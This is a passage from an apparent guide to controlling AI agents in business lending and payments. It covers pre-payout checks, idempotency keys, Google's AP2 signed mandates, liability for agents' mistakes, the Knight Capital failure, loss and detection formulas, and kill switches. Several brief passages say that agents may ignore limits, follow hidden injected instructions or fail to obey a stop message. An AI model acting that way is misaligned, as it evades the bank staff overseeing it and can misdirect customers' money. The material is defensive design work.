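The example borrower is due to repay the £200,000 at the end of year five. If it doesn't, the bank generally has until year 11 to sue, or year 17 if the loan agreement is a deed. The bank would want to keep the full record for at least that long.

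The retention policy should set one period for all the records in a case, so that no database deletes its part early. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an invented hiring platform that faces a discrimination inquiry. Some of its databases delete entries after 90 days, and others use incompatible formats. Of 10,000 decisions, the company can retrieve 8,200 and compare the reasons for only 4,800.

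### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

The bank can't keep everything forever, because the GDPR and its UK version let an organisation keep personal data only for as long as it needs the data, and people can ask for their data to be deleted. The example borrower is a company, but its file includes the director's name and bank statements that list payments to staff. The bank can refuse a deletion request while it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it for a legal claim. Those exceptions eventually end, and even while they apply, they may not cover everything in the log. For example, an agent's prompt might contain a full bank statement when the decision used only the monthly totals.

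Deletion conflicts with a hash chain, because removing an entry looks the same as tampering. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by storing the personal content separately from the part the chain protects. Each hash in the chain covers the decision and a hash of the content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The auditor can still verify what the bank decided.

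A plain digest can still reveal personal data if the original is easy to guess. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer could hash them all in under a second and find the one that matches. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before calculating the digest, then deleting that value along with the content.

Once the content is gone, nobody can replay the decision or trace the 7.55% price back to the wrong accounts. If the bank deletes the file at the end of year five and the borrower then defaults, the chain will prove that a credit officer approved the loan, but not what the officer saw.

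## Carrying out transactions, watching them and stopping them

The credit officer has granted the collateral exception, the borrower has signed the letter, and the bank is about to pay out £200,000. This is the bank's last chance to correct a mistake without having to ask for the money back.

### Checks before the money leaves

The payment software should run its own checks immediately before the payout. It should take the facts from the stored records, not from an agent's message.

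| Check | On the example loan | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Terms match | The approval, the letter and the signed acceptance all show £200,000, five years, 8.0% and £95,000 of collateral | Return the case to the credit officer |
| Approval is valid | The approval has not expired, and the officer had authority over exceptions | Get a new approval |
| Facts still hold | No insolvency notice, large new debt or sanctions match since the approval | Refer the case |
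| Security is in place | The borrower has signed the documents that give the bank its claim on the collateral | Wait |
| Account is right | The account belongs to the borrower, and the bank has confirmed its number separately | Hold the payment and call the borrower |
| Payment is the first | No earlier payout exists for this case | Return the result of the earlier payout |

An approval can expire before the offer does. Suppose the officer's approval lasts 30 days but the letter gives the borrower 45. If the borrower signs on day 40, the bank may be bound by terms whose approval has lapsed. Software should set the letter to expire no later than the approval.

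The payment software also has to enforce the bank's limits, because an agent might ignore a limit in its instructions. The software can still let two payments exceed a limit if it checks them at the same moment. Suppose the bank caps payouts at £1 million a day and has already paid £850,000. Two payments of £100,000 arrive together, both pass the check because £150,000 is left, and the total reaches £1,050,000. To prevent this, the software should reserve each sum against the cap before it pays.

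Duplicate payments often happen when an agent sends the instruction to pay, the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, and the agent tries again. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended payment, such as "case 2041, payout 1". The payment software records the key before it pays, and if it receives the same key again, it returns the result of the first attempt. The key has to come from the approval record. If the agent made up a new key for each attempt, the software would treat the second attempt as a new payment and send another £200,000.

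### What a signed payment mandate proves

Some customers now use agents to buy things and make payments, so a bank may need proof that the customer agreed. A payment mandate records what the customer has authorised. It carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key.

The best-known design is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). According to Lumar, which sells website-auditing software, in April 2026 Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. At the same time, Google released version 0.2, which added support for payments made while the customer is absent.

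*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of purchase. In one, the customer is present, and the merchant first signs a record of the goods and the price. The agent passes the record to a trusted screen, where the customer approves it. This screen must run on ordinary code, without a language model. The approval produces one mandate for the merchant and another for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain a hash of the merchant's record, so the agent can't change the basket afterwards.

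When the customer is absent, the agent works from an "open" mandate that the customer approved earlier. This mandate contains the agent's public key and limits on the purchase. The agent finds something to buy and signs the final mandate itself, and the merchant and payment companies check that the purchase falls within the limits. They have to make these checks in ordinary code because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker.

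AP2 covers purchases, but a lender could copy the design. The directors of the example borrower might authorise their agent, until 31 March, to accept a five-year loan of up to £200,000 at no more than 8.25%. An offer at 8.5% would fail the check.

A valid mandate is good evidence that someone with the right credential approved the limits and that nobody altered the transaction. It is weaker evidence of what the customer wanted, because the agent drafts the mandate from its interpretation of the request. A customer who asked for a refundable hotel room might approve a mandate that mentions only the price and the dates. A thief with the customer's unlocked phone might also approve one. The protocol also lets companies accept signatures from a list of trusted agent providers, but such a signature is only as reliable as the provider's check that the customer agreed.

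Reuse of mandates is another weak point. The protocol forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but it depends on the agent to follow this rule, and the agent may be faulty or compromised. A bank that issues payment credentials should therefore keep its own list of used mandates.

The specification explains how to verify mandates as evidence in a dispute, but does not cover how to resolve the dispute. Two FIDO working groups are still developing the standard, according to *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. As of 28 July, Lumar knew of no verified production use by an outside company, despite long lists of partners. A lender can use the design now, but customers' agents might not provide mandates.

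### Customers who send their own agents

A customer can also give an agent their password, and the agent's login may then look ordinary to the bank. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts.

Three large American banks are restricting AI agents' access to customer accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, although customers can share read-only data through certain providers. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that an agent authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would also block agents from clients' accounts.

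Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. Banks would then lose a cheap source of funding. If the bank's funding cost in the example rose from 4.5% to 5.0%, the borrower's rate would rise from 8.0% to 8.5%.

A bank that accepts agents should give each one its own credential, linked to a named customer, with limits the customer can change or cancel. For the example loan, the borrower's agent could send documents and compare terms, while a director confirms acceptance through a separate channel. According to Albu, the FCA also expects firms to work out how customers will get help when something goes wrong.

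The law on who bears the loss is unsettled. Suppose a customer tells an agent to spend up to $300 on a flight and it spends $900. The bank may see the $900 charge but not the $300 limit. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a November conference where bankers discussed this gap. A mandate with a $300 cap would have blocked the payment. But if the agent had bought the wrong flight for $290, the mandate would have been valid and there would still be a dispute over who bears the loss.

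The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits how much consumers can lose through unauthorised transactions, often to $50 if they report the problem quickly. But if a consumer gives another person their card or password, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. It is unclear whether software counts as another person. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, warns that the limit on consumers' losses may not apply when agents are involved. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may instead have to cover losses from agents' mistakes. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation.

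Some firms have decided who bears the loss from an agent's mistakes before the courts have ruled. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (2026) reported in November that big American banks were telling customers they would bear the loss if an agent made a mistake or was hacked. American Express instead extended its purchase protection to transactions by agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*.

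Regulators have started to examine the banks' terms. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported second-hand that regulators were looking at whether lenders unfairly hold customers responsible. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) followed a day later. Scrutiny is far from a ruling, but a bank that relies on such a term should plan for losing it.

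*The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), from the research group FinRegLab, called for clearer responsibility for errors and disputes, and Consumer Reports (2026) includes accountability and remedy in its proposed standard for AI. It would probably be fair to assign each loss to the party best able to prevent it. A bank that accepts a payment outside limits it could have checked should bear the loss, while the agent's provider has the best chance of preventing a bad choice within those limits.

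A bank's own insurance may not cover its share. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has issued clauses that let insurers exclude some AI-related liability, according to an opinion article in American Banker.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The standard example of automated transactions that nobody stopped in time long predates language models. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, started using new order software. A technician had installed it on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a disused program called Power Peg, and the new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

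When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old program, Power Peg. It was supposed to keep sending small orders until it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop. While handling 212 customer orders, the program made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million and needed a rescue by investors within days.

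The 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, describes several failures. Knight did not require anyone to check the technician's work. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. Knight also lacked adequate instructions for such an emergency. Its engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven good servers, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

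Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its 2010 market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls that stop an order from reaching the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an erroneous price or size, or is a duplicate. The broker must keep these safeguards under its direct control, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them each year.

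The rule doesn't cover loans or insurance policies, but most of the failures could happen at a lender. For example, a software update could miss one of eight servers, or a lending cap could be recorded in a risk committee's minutes but not built into the payment software.

A share trade binds both sides in a fraction of a second, while a business borrower takes days to sign, so a lender has time to withdraw a bad offer. But Knight could see its losses the same morning, and a lender may not see its own for years. Online insurance is closer to Knight's case, because cover can begin as soon as the customer pays. An insurer that underprices by mistake may also rise to the top of a price comparison site and sell far more policies than usual.

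### How much a fault costs before someone stops it

A bank can estimate its exposure with a simple formula:

loss = offers per hour × faulty share × loss per faulty offer × hours to detection

Suppose a larger lender makes 200 offers an hour, 5% of them have the same £4,500 pricing error as the earlier mix-up over the accounts, and staff take three hours to notice and stop the system:

200 × 0.05 × £4,500 × 3 = £135,000

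If a bad update affected every offer instead of 5%, the loss would be £2.7 million. The formula assumes that customers accept every faulty offer. If only 40% did, the £135,000 loss would fall to £54,000, though customers are more likely to accept an offer that is too cheap. At the bank in the example, which makes 20 business loans a month, a 5% fault costs £4,500 a month, so slow detection matters much less.

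To set a volume limit, the bank decides how much it can afford to lose and solves the formula for the number of offers. With a tolerance of £50,000 and a 5% fault:

£50,000 / (0.05 × £4,500) = 222 offers

If every offer could be wrong, the limit is 11. So after any change to the system, the bank could release 11 offers, have someone check them all, and only then raise the limit to 222 until the next check. The software should stop automatically at each limit.

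An alarm can shorten the time to detection. Suppose 1% of offers normally contain an error, and a second program prices offers again from separate data and finds every error. The bank can check 20 offers an hour or all 200:

| | Check 20 an hour | Check all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | 2 errors in an hour | 7 errors in an hour |
| Chance of an alarm each hour if 5% are faulty | 26% | 88% |
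| Average time to detection | 3.8 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Average loss by then | £170,000 | £51,000 |
| False alarms in 2,000 working hours | 34 | 9 |

Checking every offer is better on both counts, and it is practical when software does the checking. A lower threshold would catch faults sooner but cause more false alarms. Staff who get a false alarm every day will start to ignore the alarms, as Knight's staff ignored the emails.

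### What to watch and who may stop it

Price errors are only one kind of fault. A bank should also watch for signs that a control has stopped working:

| Signal | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Referrals under one rule fall to zero | The rule engine no longer runs that rule |
| Total payouts exceed total approvals | The system has paid twice, or paid without approval |
| An agent makes twice as many tool calls per case | The agent is stuck, or is following a hidden instruction |
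| One part of the price changes on every loan | Someone has loaded the wrong cost table |
| Complaints mention the same problem | The tests missed a fault |
| The monitoring data stops | The monitor has failed, and the system should pause |

Anyone on duty should be able to halt the system without asking the lending team, whose targets are harder to meet when it stops. Restarting should need approval from the risk department and a written explanation of the fault. A false alarm delays offers by an hour or two, which is usually a small loss compared with those in the formula, so nobody should be blamed for a halt that turns out to be unnecessary.

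The halt has to work outside the agents, because an agent might misread or never receive a message telling it to stop. Cancelling the agents' access to the email and payment tools is safer, since they then can't send anything out of the bank, whatever they do. Staff should stop the system before looking for the cause, since Knight's attempt to repair a live system made its losses worse.

Halting the agents doesn't cancel offers that customers have already received. Under English law, a firm can usually withdraw an offer until the customer accepts it, but the withdrawal has to reach the customer. So the bank needs a list of every open offer and a withdrawal message ready to send. It should also rehearse the halt and time it, because the hours to detection in the formula include the time the halt takes.

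Manual work can replace only part of the system's output. If eight underwriters each need half an hour per case, they can handle 16 cases an hour, or 8% of the usual 200. The bank should decide in advance which customers come first, such as those who need the money this week, and tell the others to expect a delay. If the fault is in a language model, the pricing software and rule engine can keep running while staff enter the £95,000 by hand. Underwriters who never work this way will forget how, so each should prepare a few cases by hand every month.

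UK regulators' operational resilience rules already require banks to identify their important services and set a maximum tolerable disruption for each one. Stopping the agents causes another failure if it leaves the bank unable to lend for longer than that limit.

### Finding and compensating the affected customers

The bank should look for affected customers itself rather than wait for complaints, because customers who have paid too much rarely know it. It should work out when the fault began, which may be long before the alarm, and use the stored records to find every case that passed through the faulty component. It can then rerun those cases with the fault corrected and compare the results.

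Suppose a fault had raised the example borrower's default estimate from 2% to 3%, which raised the loan's rate from 8.0% to 8.45%. After 18 months, the borrower would have overpaid £1,350. The bank should refund that with interest and correct the rate for the remaining years. If the fault had set the rate too low, the bank would normally have to accept the loss, because it can't raise the rate in a signed agreement just because it made a mistake.

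Customers whom the system wrongly refused are harder to compensate. One may have borrowed elsewhere at 9.0%, which on £200,000 costs £2,000 more a year, and another may have given up buying a machine. The bank can offer to reconsider the application and pay for losses the customer can show. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act when they find they have harmed retail customers. It doesn't cover the example loan, but many small companies can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a bank to pay.

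### When many firms depend on the same suppliers

A bank can stop its own agents, but it can't control an outage at a supplier. DIGIT reports that in the October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of firms' cloud and computing relationships. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. They provided 53% of highly material systems, up from 35%, although the two surveys covered different sets of firms.

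A second model is a weaker backup if it runs on the same cloud as the first. Suppose each model is unavailable for 0.5% of the year, or 44 hours. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. If failures of the shared cloud cause about 26 of those 44 hours, both are down together for about 26 hours. The backup also has to pass the bank's tests before it is needed, because a different model will read some documents differently.

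UK law lets the Treasury designate critical suppliers to the financial sector, and regulators can then oversee those suppliers directly. European supervisors have a similar power and designated 19 technology suppliers in November 2025. This oversight can make an outage less likely, but it does little to prevent a model that works as intended from leading many firms to the same decision.

If the model shared by the 40 lenders in the earlier example started rating restaurants as riskier, all of them would cut lending to restaurants at once. Financially sound restaurants then couldn't refinance their loans and some would default, which would make the higher risk rating look correct. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned in April 2025 that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks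 and misprice credit.

Customers' agents could act together too. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, mostly because they had heard the same worrying news. If millions of people used agents that move money to the safest or best-paying account, a rumour could cause a similar run at night, before anyone at the bank had read it. Nobody has seen this happen, and the American banks' restrictions make it less likely for now.

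The main systemic concern in the October survey was that AI would amplify cyber risk. DIGIT reports that 57% of respondents rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyber threats as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years. These figures are firms' opinions, but they have some basis because firms share suppliers. A hidden instruction that works on one bank's research agent may work on every agent built on the same model.

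A single bank can't see what other lenders' agents are doing, but it can limit how fast its own lending changes. If approvals for one industry, such as restaurants, fall by more than, say, a fifth in a week, the software could hold further refusals until the risk committee has looked at the evidence. The committee may agree with the model, but then people have made the decision and can consider that other lenders may be pulling out too.
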